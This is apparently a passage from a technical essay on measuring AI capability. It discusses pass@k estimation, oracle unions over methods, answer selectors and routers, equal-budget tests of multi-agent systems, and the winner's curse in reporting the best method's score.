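The expected number of disagreements between two runs is 2N[p̄(1 − p̄) − V], where p̄ is the average chance of success and V is its variance across the N tasks. For a given average, the more the tasks differ in difficulty, the less two runs disagree. Suppose the model was certain to solve 25 of the tasks and had an even chance on the other 14. It would still solve 32 on average, but two runs would disagree on only 7 on average and together solve 35.5. They would disagree on 12 or more less than 1 percent of the time. So the result Nadgir and colleagues reported could be pure luck or strong evidence of a real difference, depending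 on how much the tasks differ in difficulty.

Two systems with the same average score can also gain different amounts from extra attempts. *GameLogicBench* (2026), a test of coding agents on video game logic, reports three runs each for several models. GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3 both solved 34.7 percent of tasks on average, but Kimi-K3 was less consistent, so it gained more from extra attempts. It solved 51.4 percent of tasks at least once and 15.3 percent every time, compared with 48.6 percent and 22.2 percent for GLM-5.2.

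*CWE-bench* (2026), a set of 250 security repair tasks, shows the same effect in newer models. With four attempts per task, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 198 tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 182, although their average scores were within three points of each other. Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon together solved 226, but they had twelve attempts per task between them, so the fair comparison would be with twelve attempts by Claude Opus 5.5 alone. To match the combined score, Claude Opus 5.5 would have to use its eight extra attempts to solve 28 of the 52 tasks it failed in the first four.

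### Estimating pass@k from a few runs

Agent runs are expensive, and an evaluator may have only five per task when the union has ten or more. The unbiased estimator does not work when k is larger than n. Several researchers instead estimate how the chances of success are spread across tasks. They describe the spread with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to the number of successes on each task. The fitted curve, with parameters α and β, gives pass@k for any k:

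pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, a standard mathematical function. If the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1 (α = β = 1), this works out to k/(k + 1). A second run then raises the score from 50 percent to 67 percent, not to the 75 percent that identical tasks would give.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier method of this type. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) uses a mixture of up to four Beta distributions. They tested it on 104 combinations of models and benchmarks, giving it only five of the 80 recorded attempts per task. They estimated the chance that 60 attempts all succeed and the average of pass@1 through pass@60. Using the observed success rates directly gave errors of 13 to 15 points. The mixture's errors were 1.4 points on 3,600 graduate-level science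 questions and 5 to 7 points on sets of 30 to 53 mathematics problems.

The uncertainty is large on small benchmarks. With 30 problems and five attempts each, the 95 percent intervals were 25 to 30 points wide, which is often more than the union's lead. Tironi and colleagues recommend the unbiased estimator whenever there are at least k attempts per task, and the mixture only for larger k and for the intervals. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, found that allowing explicitly for a group of tasks that the model never solves helps on some benchmarks. Without that allowance, a smooth curve may give those tasks a small chance of success, and enough attempts would then appear to solve them. This problem grows with k but is modest when k is only the number of methods in the union.

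### What remains when researchers control for attempts

The most direct control replaces the different methods with copies of one method. Xu and colleagues had language models write programs to help a fixed solver, GLM-5.3-Flash, with mathematics problems. They ran eight of these programs and a simple baseline three times each on 386 problems, then did the same with nine identical copies of the baseline. In each group, they selected the program with the best three-run average for each problem. The combined score was 2.33 points higher than that of the best single program for the different programs, and 2.16 points higher for the identical copies, where one copy can outscore another only by chance. After 27 runs per problem, each group had solved 98.70 percent of the problems at least once.

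The programs did behave differently, but mostly they did worse than the baseline. On 100 problems, at least one program did worse in all three repeats. There was only one problem where any program did better in all three. This happened because the grader accepted "12th grade" from the programs but rejected the baseline's version of the same answer.

The programs may still have had useful specialities. The baseline already solved about 96 percent of the problems, so there was little left to gain. Xu and colleagues also simulated two specialists that each solved 95 percent of one half of the problems and 60 percent of the other, alongside seven programs that solved 60 percent of both halves. Their test for specialisation never detected this large difference with three repeats, but always did with ten.

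A control can also use existing runs. In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) trained one vision-language model five times with different random seeds and recorded 16 answers from each version to each of 240 geometry problems. They counted a problem as covered if a version answered it correctly at least 10 percent of the time. Choosing the best version for each problem covered 11.3 percentage points more problems than using the best single version throughout. They then pooled the 80 answers to each problem, randomly reassigned them to the five versions and recalculated the gap. Over 2,000 reshuffles, the gap averaged 9.6 points, so chance could account for about 85 percent of the apparent advantage.

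The remainder was not statistically significant, though the test would miss a true gap of 5 points about half the time. With 64 new answers per version, the observed gap fell to 5.8 points and the reshuffled gap to 4.7. Training versions more heavily on different datasets produced specialisation that the test detected.

More of the gap can remain when the candidates differ more. *VidRouteBench* (2026), which covers video generators and their settings, picked the best option for each prompt on one random seed and scored it on another, and 47 percent of the gap remained. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) reports ten answers from each of nine language models to 5,000 questions. Choosing the best model for each question gave 82.7 percent with one answer per model. Judging each model by the majority of its ten answers gave a similar figure, which indicates that much of that gap was real. These studies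 define the gap differently, so their percentages are not strictly comparable, and nine different models are likely to differ more than nine prompts for the same model.

*Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) examines web agents that solved 2 to 36 percent of their tasks. The tasks on which the choice of method seemed to matter were the same ones whose outcomes flipped between identical reruns.

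Changing the scaffold can sometimes solve a task that no realistic number of extra attempts with the original scaffold would. Kim and colleagues describe a question about who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold used its second search to repeat the question and never reached the relevant page in 128 runs. An optimised scaffold searched for the producer's name instead, and it found the page in 125 of 128 runs and gave the right answer in 122.

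Such cases were a minority on LawBench, where the task is to predict criminal charges. The optimised scaffold raised GPT-OSS-20B's pass@1 by 25 points, but 21 of those came from tasks that the original also solved at least once in 64 attempts. At pass@64 the lead was only 3 points. The optimised scaffold solved seven tasks that the original never did, but missed four that the original solved. Together they solved 60 of 100 tasks, against 56 for the optimised scaffold alone. Part of that 4-point difference may come from the two scaffolds having twice as many attempts combined.

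### Equal-budget tests of multi-agent systems

The same problem arises within a single method when several copies of a model work together. In a debate, for example, five agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. If the group beats one agent answering once, the gain may come from the discussion or from starting with five answers instead of one.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies. They included 123 cases in which a multi-agent system beat a single pass and the study also reported a baseline that combined several independent answers. In 53 of those cases, the advantage disappeared against that baseline. In one study, a single run averaged 67.0 percent, a debate among five agents scored 71.5 percent, and a majority vote over the five agents' initial answers scored 74.7 percent. Debate therefore scored 4.5 points above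 a single run but about 3 points below a vote taken before the discussion began.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi cautions that the nine studies are not a random sample, since six of them were sceptical audits, and most of the 53 lost advantages were small enough to be noise. But in a separate experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, debate also showed no advantage over voting, despite using more tokens. Debate scored 56.7 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, using about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote over 16 independent answers scored 58.1 percent using about 14,000. The difference in scores was not statistically significant.

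Agents that act in an environment gave a similar result. In *At Equal Inference Cost*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) optimised the prompts of a single agent and of a planner-executor-critic team, giving each prompt search the same number of model calls. On 134 simulated household tasks, the team solved 76.9 percent and the single agent 75.4 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain, and the team needed 1.8 times as many calls per task. On a shopping benchmark, the team scored lower than the single agent. Both systems used a 7-billion-parameter model, which may be too weak to benefit from separate roles.

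Equal budgets are hard to enforce. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), Tran and Kiela gave single-agent and multi-agent systems the same limit on reasoning tokens. On questions that required combining several facts, with a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.1 percent as a single agent and 50.7 percent in a sequential pipeline. With a limit of 100 tokens, the single agent scored 33.3 percent and the pipeline 46.2 percent. But at the lower limit the pipeline wrote an estimated 750 tokens of visible text and the single agent about 200, so the pipeline may have scored higher because it reasoned in visible text, which the limit didn't count.

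Other results favour dividing the work. Meyerson and colleagues' million-step Tower of Hanoi solution is an extreme case. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, argue that the studies disagree because they test different bottlenecks. A single agent makes more errors as its context fills up, while a team loses information whenever one agent summarises its work for the next. Dividing a task helps once the task is long enough for the context errors to do more harm than the lost information. If the context stays short, or the model's accuracy does not fall as it grows, a single agent does better.

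They tested this by having the model keep a ledger through a long series of transactions. From measurements of the two costs, they calculated that a chain of agents handling five steps each should start to outperform a single agent at about ten steps. The chain did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time. The test covered only one task and one model. It included no ledger shorter than 20 steps, so the predicted crossover point is unconfirmed.

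Their model also implies a limit to what more samples can achieve, because parallel attempts by the same model share some failures. No number of attempts can reduce the error rate below the rate at which they all fail together. A different method can lower it further only if it solves some of the tasks on which all those attempts fail.

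## Who could reach the combined score without knowing the answers?

Someone can reach the oracle union in practice only if they can tell a success from a failure, can pay for every attempt, and lose nothing when an attempt fails. Whether these conditions hold depends mostly on the task.

### When success is obvious

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a kind of security contest, the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text called the flag, and can tell when they have found it. Formal mathematics is similar because a proof checker can verify a proof written in a language such as Lean. In both cases the user can try one method after another and stop at the first success, so the right estimate is the oracle union, or pass@k of a single method if that solves more tasks for the same money.

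Stopping early also lowers the cost of the union. In the earlier two-task example, running both the prompt and the agent loop cost $1.10 per task. A user with a checker can try the 10-cent prompt first and pay for the loop only if the prompt fails. This approach solves just as many tasks and costs an average of 20 cents for Task A and $1.00 for Task B, or 60 cents per task.

A failed exploit only wastes some tokens in a practice exercise, but on a live network it may set off an alarm, and the attacker may get no second try. An evaluator who uses exercises to estimate what a real attacker could do therefore has to decide how many failures the attacker could make before being stopped, and count only that many attempts.

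### When testing is slow or costly

Suppose the model's answer is a laboratory protocol. A user can generate a hundred protocols in an afternoon, but trying one takes two weeks and uses up materials. The number of tests is therefore the limit that matters, and the right estimate is the chance that at least one of the few protocols the user chooses to test will work.

Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, study this arrangement mathematically. A system generates N answers, submits k of them, and succeeds if any of the k is right. An evaluator can apply the same measure to recorded attempts by having a selector rank them without the answer key, then checking whether any of the top k succeeded. If k equals N, the result is the union.

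Even a user with no selector benefits from the extra candidates. If two of ten protocols work and the user tests three at random, the chance of finding a working one is 1 − C(8, 3)/C(10, 3), or 53 percent, while the union would count the task as solved.

### When only one attempt is possible

When an attempt is itself a final action, such as sending a message to someone who will read it once, the user must choose a method before seeing any result. The ceiling is then the perfect router's score.

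The union can be far higher than this. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, describes ten models that each have a 10 percent chance of answering a question correctly. With one attempt, no router can do better than 10 percent, but at least one of ten independent answers will be right 65 percent of the time. The difference was smaller in real data from 11 open models with 30 recorded responses each. Assuming the models' successes are independent, the union beat the perfect one-attempt choice by 0.4 points on GSM8K, 3.5 on MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and 5.1 on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science). The models ran at a temperature of 0.2, which keeps repeated answers similar, and a higher temperature would probably widen the difference.

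Often, though, the user can generate many answers and only has to submit one. A programmer can ask ten agents for a patch and merge the best. The right estimate is then the best-of-k score with the selector the user actually has. This can exceed the perfect router's score, because the selection is made after the answers are finished, but it cannot exceed the union. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proves more generally that a rule which only picks among given answers cannot beat an oracle that picks the best one for each item.

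### How a selector picks an answer

The simplest selector is a majority vote, which submits the most common answer. It needs no judge and works well if the wrong answers differ from one another. But if a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time, more attempts make that wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

Two correct programs are rarely identical, so a vote on code can't just count exact matches. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) reports that Agentless removes superficial differences between patches and picks the most frequent one, while CodeShellAgent groups similar patches and picks the one nearest the centre of the largest group.

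A language model can also act as the judge, by scoring each answer separately or by comparing answers in pairs. According to the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), scoring needs fewer calls to the judge, but the scores have to mean the same thing for every candidate, a problem that comparison avoids. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026), Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues tested both methods on GSM-Plus, a set of mathematics problems. Pairwise comparison captured 77 to 80 percent of the possible gain whether there were two, four or eight candidates. Separate scoring captured less as the number of candidates grew, because the share of problems with a tie for the top score rose from 56 to 93 percent.

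For code, the selector can run tests. The user doesn't have the benchmark's hidden tests, so the models have to write their own. Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *CodeMonkeys*, did this in three steps:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ten patches for each issue, each with a test script meant to reproduce the bug.
2. The system ran all ten tests on all ten patches and kept the three patches that passed the most tests.
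3. The model wrote new tests to tell those three apart, looked at the results and chose one.

The filter in the second step was important. The model did worse than taking the patch that passed the most tests when it chose among all ten patches, but better when it chose among the top three. Selection made up only about 6 percent of the total cost.

Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Kozuchi Agent*, used a similar method but without a model as the final judge. They ran the same agent eight times per issue with Qwen3.5-27B, then ran the tests from all eight runs on every patch. Tests that the patch had not broken anything else counted for 70 percent of its score, and tests that the bug was gone counted for the rest. The shortest patch won ties. This solved 376 of 500 issues in the team's own grading, compared with 346 when they judged each patch only by the tests from its own run. If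 a patch is based on a wrong reading of the issue, the tests from the same run probably are too, which may be why adding tests from other runs helped.

Ties affected 304 of the 495 issues for which the team had results. A much simpler rule, which took the first candidate in order of size, solved 362 issues. A single run solved about 338 on average, so much of the gain over a single run didn't require any testing.

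### Why more attempts can make selection worse

By 2024, researchers had found that the share of tasks with at least one correct answer kept rising as the number of samples grew by several orders of magnitude. This suggested resampling until an answer passes a check. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) pointed out that the available checks are often unit tests or model judges, which accept some wrong answers.

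Suppose 30 percent of a model's attempts at a task are right and pass the check, 2 percent are wrong but pass anyway, and 68 percent fail. A user who picks at random among the attempts that passed will be right with probability

0.30/0.32 × (1 − 0.68ᵏ)

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right, and the second is the chance that at least one of the k attempts passes. As k grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the score levels off at 94 percent.

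Now suppose the selector scores each answer and submits the one with the highest score, and the same 2 percent of attempts, all wrong, score higher than the right ones. The user then succeeds only if none of these attempts appears and at least one right answer does, which has probability 0.98ᵏ − 0.68ᵏ.

| Attempts | At least one is right | Random choice among accepted answers | Highest-scoring answer |
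|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

As the number of attempts grows, the selector's highest-scoring answer gets better and then much worse, because each new attempt is another chance to produce a mistake that the selector scores highly. Testing this selector with ten attempts would not reveal the decline at fifty.

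False acceptances do the most harm on hard tasks. Suppose 1 percent of attempts are right, 2 percent are wrong but pass, and the submission is chosen at random from the accepted answers. The chance of submitting a right answer then levels off at one in three as attempts increase. If the model can't solve the task at all, every accepted answer is wrong, and the chance of submitting one rises from 2 percent with one attempt to 64 percent with fifty. Much of the union's lead comes from rarely solved tasks, where an imperfect check is least reliable.

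As a remedy, Di and colleagues propose Best-of-Majority, which combines voting with scoring. It generates N answers, groups the equivalent ones, discards any that appear less often than a set threshold, and submits the k highest-scoring answers that remain. If all the right attempts in the example give the same answer, then with a hundred attempts and a threshold of 10 percent, the method would keep the right answer, discard the rare mistakes with high scores, and almost always succeed.

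This works more generally because a scorer can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about rare answers. Let ε be the scorer's root-mean-square error over the answers the model gives. An answer with frequency q can have an error as large as ε/√q. Among N attempts, answers with a frequency of about 1/N will appear, so the largest error can grow in proportion to √N. Discarding answers with a frequency below α limits the error to ε/√α, however many attempts there are.

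Di and colleagues tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics problems. As N rose from 100 to 2,000, the accuracy of choosing the highest-scoring answer tended to fall, while Best-of-Majority's accuracy stayed roughly level and was higher from 200 attempts onward. But the threshold has to be lower than the right answer's frequency, and the user doesn't know that frequency. A right answer that only one method produces, and only occasionally, is likely to be discarded.

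### How much of the gap selectors capture

The share of the gap captured is

(selected score − single-attempt score) / (oracle score − single-attempt score)

It is 0 for a selector that does no better than a single attempt and 1 for a perfect one.

| Candidates | Single attempt | Selected | Oracle | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, ten attempts (Ehrlich and colleagues) | 45.8 | 57.4 | 69.8 | 48% |
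| SWE-bench Verified, five different systems (Ehrlich and colleagues) | 60.9 | 66.2 | 80.8 | 27% |
| SWE-bench Verified, eight attempts (Bahrami and colleagues) | 67.7 | 74.8 | 81.6 | 51% |
| SWE-bench Verified, eight attempts (Sunkaraneni and colleagues) | 67.0 | 76.4 | 79.0 | 78% |
| MATH, levels 4–5 (Sunkaraneni and colleagues) | 48.8 | 71.2 | 75.0 | 85% |
| miniF2F-hard, formal proofs (Sunkaraneni and colleagues) | 19.5 | 25.0 | 32.3 | 43% |

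In the first three rows, the single-attempt score is the average over the candidates. For the 78 percent result, the single-attempt score comes from a separate run of the same model, GPT-5.4 nano, so that share is slightly less certain.

Selectors thus captured about half to three-quarters of the gap when they chose among one system's repeated attempts at software issues. They did worse with candidates from different systems. Ehrlich and colleagues applied their selector to patches from five systems and captured 27 percent of the gap, or 19 percent if the baseline is the best of the five systems, which scored 62.8. Zhang and colleagues' review committee captured about a third when choosing among ten different agents. This may mean that a union over methods is harder to realise than pass@k of one method. The evidence is thin, though, because both results come from older models, and Ehrlich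 and colleagues skipped their test-based filter when they combined the systems.

The loss can also be measured in attempts. Bahrami and colleagues calculate that a perfect selector would have needed only about 2.2 attempts to match what their selector achieved with eight.

On miniF2F, the right estimate depends on whether the user can run the proof checker. A judge without access to the checker reached 25.0 percent, but a user who ran it on each candidate would reach the oracle score of 32.3 percent without a judge.

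The result also depends on what information the selector has. Sunkaraneni and colleagues kept a set of patches by Qwen3.6-27B fixed and gave the judge access to the rest of the code repository. The score rose from 67.0 to 69.6 percent, and the share captured from 24 to 40 percent. In other cases, a simple rule beat the judge, or a judge that tended to prefer wrong answers made the results worse than not selecting at all.

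Asking the same judge again helped less. In the GPT-5.4 nano experiment, one comparison per pair of patches gave 75.5 percent and three gave 76.2, with little improvement after that. In theory, repeated votes can turn even a slight preference for right answers into near certainty, but only if the judge has that preference on every pair. If it consistently prefers the wrong patch on some issue, more votes won't correct the error.

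### What routers capture

A router has less information than a selector because it chooses a method before seeing any answers. It usually predicts each method's chance of success on a new task from that method's results on similar tasks.

Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, tested routers on eight small open models and four benchmarks. On average, the best fixed model for each benchmark scored 69.9 percent, the best router 71.9 and the oracle 92.0. The router closed between 7.5 and 14.4 percent of the gap between the best fixed model and the oracle, depending on the benchmark. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, so the oracle gets some credit for lucky guesses that no router could foresee. But the router closed just as little of the gap on the fourth, GSM8K, where guessing hardly helps.

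Larger comparisons found similar results. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), covering 33 models and 21 datasets, found that most routing methods perform similarly and that several recent ones, including commercial products, do not reliably beat a simple baseline. In the averages Shihab and colleagues quote from it, the best single model scored 68.0, the best router 71.9 and the oracle 91.6, so the router closed 17 percent of the gap between the best single model and the oracle. *The Routing Plateau* reports a similar limit for 21 routers on five benchmarks.

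Routers for agents can look much better, depending on the baseline. In *HM-Router*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a router to choose among 293 pairings of a model with a scaffold on 12 agent benchmarks. It reached 73.9 percent of the oracle's accuracy, against 49.6 percent for a random choice, closing 48 percent of the gap between random choice and the oracle. But few users would choose at random, and a more realistic baseline is to always use the pairing with the best record. The team compared the router with that baseline in a separate test, in which they hid the results of the strongest tenth of the pairings. Among the remaining pairings, the router reached 64.2 percent, the baseline 61.2 percent and the oracle 98.3 percent, so the router closed only 8 percent of the gap between the baseline and the oracle.

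These routers mostly choose between models. The router in *Object-Oriented Harness* (2026) chooses among scaffolds for a fixed model, which is closer to the problem of one model with several methods. On office tasks such as writing documents and editing spreadsheets, the task description helped identify the right scaffold. On two other benchmarks, failures had less to do with the task's subject. Agents left required changes unfinished or ran out of tool calls. Seeing a first attempt helped the router on these benchmarks, but a user who gets only one attempt wouldn't have that information when choosing a scaffold.

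### Teams that share what they find

Ferrario's limit applies to rules that pick among finished answers. Agents that exchange information while they work can produce an answer that none of them would have reached alone, so the union of separate attempts isn't necessarily the ceiling even for a user with a perfect checker.

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12 long tasks, including formal proofs, exploit development and code for graphics processors. An automatic scorer rated every submission. The researchers compared 100 separate Qwen3.8-27B agents with ten teams of ten, in which agents shared notes on a forum, and kept the best result from each group. The teams did better on 10 of the 12 tasks. On one task, formalising a difficult proof, the best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0 out of 100 on average, and the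 best of ten teams scored 54.8.

If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln N). The second term grows very slowly, so extra attempts soon add little. A team of ten uses as much budget as ten single agents, which leaves fewer attempts to choose from, but a higher mean can more than make up for this. On a network node-classification task, a single agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and a team averaged 79.0. The team's advantage was 2.3 standard deviations, and by the formula, teams needed only 1.4 to come out ahead. The formula correctly predicted which approach would win on 9 of the 12 tasks.

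A single team of 100 did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried it, because it produced only one result, so there was nothing to choose from.

Teams of agents can also help when the user has no checker. In *AgentRadio*, Ren, Zang and colleagues (2026) asked agents difficult questions about large codebases. One Claude Opus 4.6 agent answered 32.3 percent correctly, and a team of four that exchanged messages while working answered 62.1 percent, at about six times the cost. With a similar budget, the best of six complete single-agent runs scored 37.9 percent. That figure appears to be the highest-scoring run's total and not the union of all six, which would be higher, so the comparison doesn't show that the team beat the union. But a user could get the team's score without an answer key.

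### Today's selector and tomorrow's user

One objection to reporting the selected score is that it depends on which selector the evaluator happened to build. Users will have better selectors later, and some already have more information than the evaluator's selector used. The same patches became more valuable once the judge had access to the repository, which supports this objection. A company that owns the code, or a laboratory with its own equipment, may have better information still. Shihab and colleagues similarly argue that the failure of every router tested doesn't prove that the task description lacks the information a better router would need.

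The reply is that the union assumes a user who can tell which answer is right, and that user may never exist. Nobody can identify the right attempt just by making more of them. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove this with a set of tasks in which nearly every answer is correct, but the model produces the same mix of answers whichever one is wrong, so more sampling can't help a selector avoid the wrong one. The selector needs information from another source, such as a test, a proof checker or an expert, and some tasks may have no such source available in time.

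I think the objection is strongest where users lack only a checker that someone could build and share. One good test suite or simulator would then bring many users close to the combined score, and a developer who had planned only for the selected score could be unprepared for its release. The objection is much weaker where the task itself is the obstacle. A better selector will not shorten a two-week experiment or undo a failed attempt that alerted the target. When only one attempt is possible, even a perfect router cannot predict which of several equally promising methods will succeed by chance.

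## How much does choosing the best method inflate its score?

The best single method gives the lowest of the three estimates, and a user needs no router or checker to reach it. But an evaluator who tests several methods and reports the top score will usually overstate that method's performance. The top scorer on a finite test tends to be both good and lucky, and the luck does not carry over to new tasks. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the company that wins an oil lease is often the one that most overestimated the oil.

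### The size of the winner's curse

Suppose ten methods each have a true score of 50 percent, and an evaluator runs each once on 100 tasks. Each measured score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the expected overestimate when all the candidates are equally good:

inflation = σ × e(M)

Here σ is the standard error of one score, and e(M) is the expected maximum of M independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten methods e(M) is about 1.54, so the highest-scoring method scores 57.7 percent on average, 7.7 points above its true score.

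| Equally good methods tested | 50 tasks | 100 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 8.2 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 7.7 | 3.4 |
| 50 | 15.9 | 11.2 | 5.0 |

These figures, in percentage points, assume that the methods' errors are independent. In practice, all the methods are tested on the same tasks, so they all score higher if the test happens to contain many easy ones. This shared luck doesn't affect which method wins, and it averages out to zero over many tests. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ten methods, 100 tasks and a correlation of 0.6, the winner's score is 4.9 points too high.

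Real differences between the methods shrink the inflation further. Let λ be the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from true differences. Arbuzov's formula then becomes σ√(1 − λ) × e(M). Suppose the true scores of the ten methods have a standard deviation of 5 points, the same as the measurement error. Then λ is one half and, with independent errors, the winner's score is 5.4 points too high. Its true score is also 5.4 points above the average method's, so it may well still be a sensible choice.

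Testing methods on different numbers of tasks also distorts the choice of the best one. If an evaluator runs a simple prompt on 300 tasks and a compute-intensive agent loop on 30 of them, the loop's score is much noisier. Among several equally good methods, those with the noisiest scores will rank first, and last, more often than the others.

### Choosing once or choosing for every task

Taking the best score on each task inflates the result far more than choosing one method for the whole test. Suppose the evaluator runs the ten methods five times on each of the 100 tasks, and every run has a 50 percent chance of success. Each method's overall score rests on 500 runs, and the best of the ten scores will be 3.4 points too high on average. But a method's success rate on a single task rests on only five runs, with a standard error of 22 points. An evaluator who takes the highest of the ten rates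 on each task and averages them will report about 83 percent, although every method's true success rate is 50 percent.

With the same data, choosing the best method for each task and then averaging inflates the score more than averaging each method's scores over tasks and then choosing. Averaging first cancels most of the luck, but choosing first favors lucky results on every task, and averaging afterwards can't remove that bias.

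*DeltaScience* (2026) reports a score of the second kind. The benchmark has 65 private scientific tasks, such as reconstructing the boundary of a fusion plasma. Eleven entrants, each a model paired with a scaffold, attempted every task five times, with each run scored from 0 to 100. The top entrant, GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex, averaged 61.3. Taking the highest five-run average on each task gives a "best-of-11 oracle" of 69.6.

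Luck probably accounts for less than 3 points of that 8-point gap. For the median entrant-task pair, the five scores had a standard deviation of 4.0 points, so their average has a standard error of 1.8. If all eleven entrants were equally good at every task and every average had this standard error, taking the highest average on each task would add about 2.8 points. The entrants' actual overall averages ranged from 19.8 to 61.3, so fewer of them could have been competing for the top score on a typical task, and luck would add less.

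Some cases are much noisier than the median, however. On the plasma task, the model HY4 in the CodeBuddy scaffold scored 100 three times, 64.2 once and 0 once, when it ran out of time. The average of these five scores has a standard error of about 20 points.

At least some of the gap is probably real. Other entrants beat the leader by more than 5 points on 12 of the tasks. The remaining 53 tasks add at most 5 points each, so those 12 must account for at least half the total gap, with an average lead of about 23 points. That is much larger than the typical noise, though not larger than the noise in the plasma example.

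With five runs per task, the evaluator can check for this inflation directly by choosing the best entrant for each task using three of the runs and scoring it on the other two. Even a corrected figure would not estimate one model's ceiling, because the eleven entrants used ten different models.

### Tuning a method on the test tasks

In both kinds of choice so far, the list of methods was fixed before the test, but often it isn't. An engineer runs an agent, reads the failures, changes the prompt and runs it again on the same tasks. The method gradually comes to fit those tasks, and there is no longer a fixed number of candidates to put into the formula. In the extreme case, the prompt ends up containing the answers and the method scores 100 percent. Running it again on the same tasks would give the same score, so only new tasks can reveal the problem.

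Published scores can reflect a favourable choice of prompt even when nobody intended it. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, studied six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. With help from language models, they wrote about 40 reasonable prompts for each of 11 tasks, then compared the resulting scores with those on a public leaderboard. For most models, the leaderboard score tended to be above the median score from the 40 prompts. However, some models in the BGE family had reported scores far below what an ordinary prompt would give.

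Prompt choice also changed the ranking. When bge-large used its best prompt for each task and the other models kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third. Someone who chose the prompts for all six models could rank any of them first, including the one that normally came last.

This is only partly a winner's curse, because a better prompt is a real improvement. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen note that trying a few prompts can raise a user's score by up to 10 percentage points with almost no effort. The reported score may therefore be about right for someone who uses the same prompt but too high for someone who writes their own. Separating a good prompt from a lucky one would require testing the chosen prompts on new examples. The study covered only small models, with at most 0.6 billion parameters.

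### SIREN: scoring the search as a whole

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* that evaluations should score the whole procedure of searching for a method and then using it. Suppose a developer gives a program a fixed budget to search for good prompts and deploys the one it returns. The quantity to estimate is the procedure's average score on new tasks, as a function of the budget, rather than the winning prompt's score on the tasks used in the search.

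Their method, SIREN, starts when the search is over. The evaluator freezes the shortlist of candidate prompts and takes a set of questions that the search never used, then follows four steps:

1. Split the questions at random into two halves.
2. Score every candidate on the first half, and give the better ones more weight.
3. Calculate the weighted average of the candidates' scores on the second half.
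4. Repeat with other random splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

Within each split, a candidate's luck on the first half can raise its weight but cannot raise its score on the second.

To get a margin of error, Zhang and colleagues use a bootstrap, a way of estimating uncertainty by randomly reweighting the data. They calculate how much each question moves the final estimate, both through the scores on the second half and through the weights. They then multiply these contributions by random numbers 2,000 times and measure how much the total varies. This accounts for uncertainty about which candidate is best without repeating the search. In simulations with 100 to 2,000 questions, the 95 percent intervals contained the true value 93.9 to 95.9 percent of the time.

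Another simulation compared two equally good systems that got different amounts of search. Every version of both systems had a true score of about 59.6 percent on a 500-question test. System B's reported score was always the best of 3 versions, while System A's was the best of anywhere from 3 to 50.

| Versions of A tried | Inflation of A's best score (points) | How often A appears better than B |
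|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 48% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 62% |
| 10 | 3.1 | 76% |
| 20 | 3.7 | 86% |
| 50 | 4.0 | 94% |

The formula predicts this inflation well. In the simulation, the part of the error that versions do not share is about 1.9 points, so the formula gives an inflation of 1.6 points for 3 versions and 4.3 for 50. SIREN's estimate of A was never off by more than 0.3 points on average. SIREN also never declared a false winner, but comparing it with the ordinary method on this is not quite fair. It named a winner only if the two 95 percent intervals did not overlap, while the ordinary method named whichever system scored higher.

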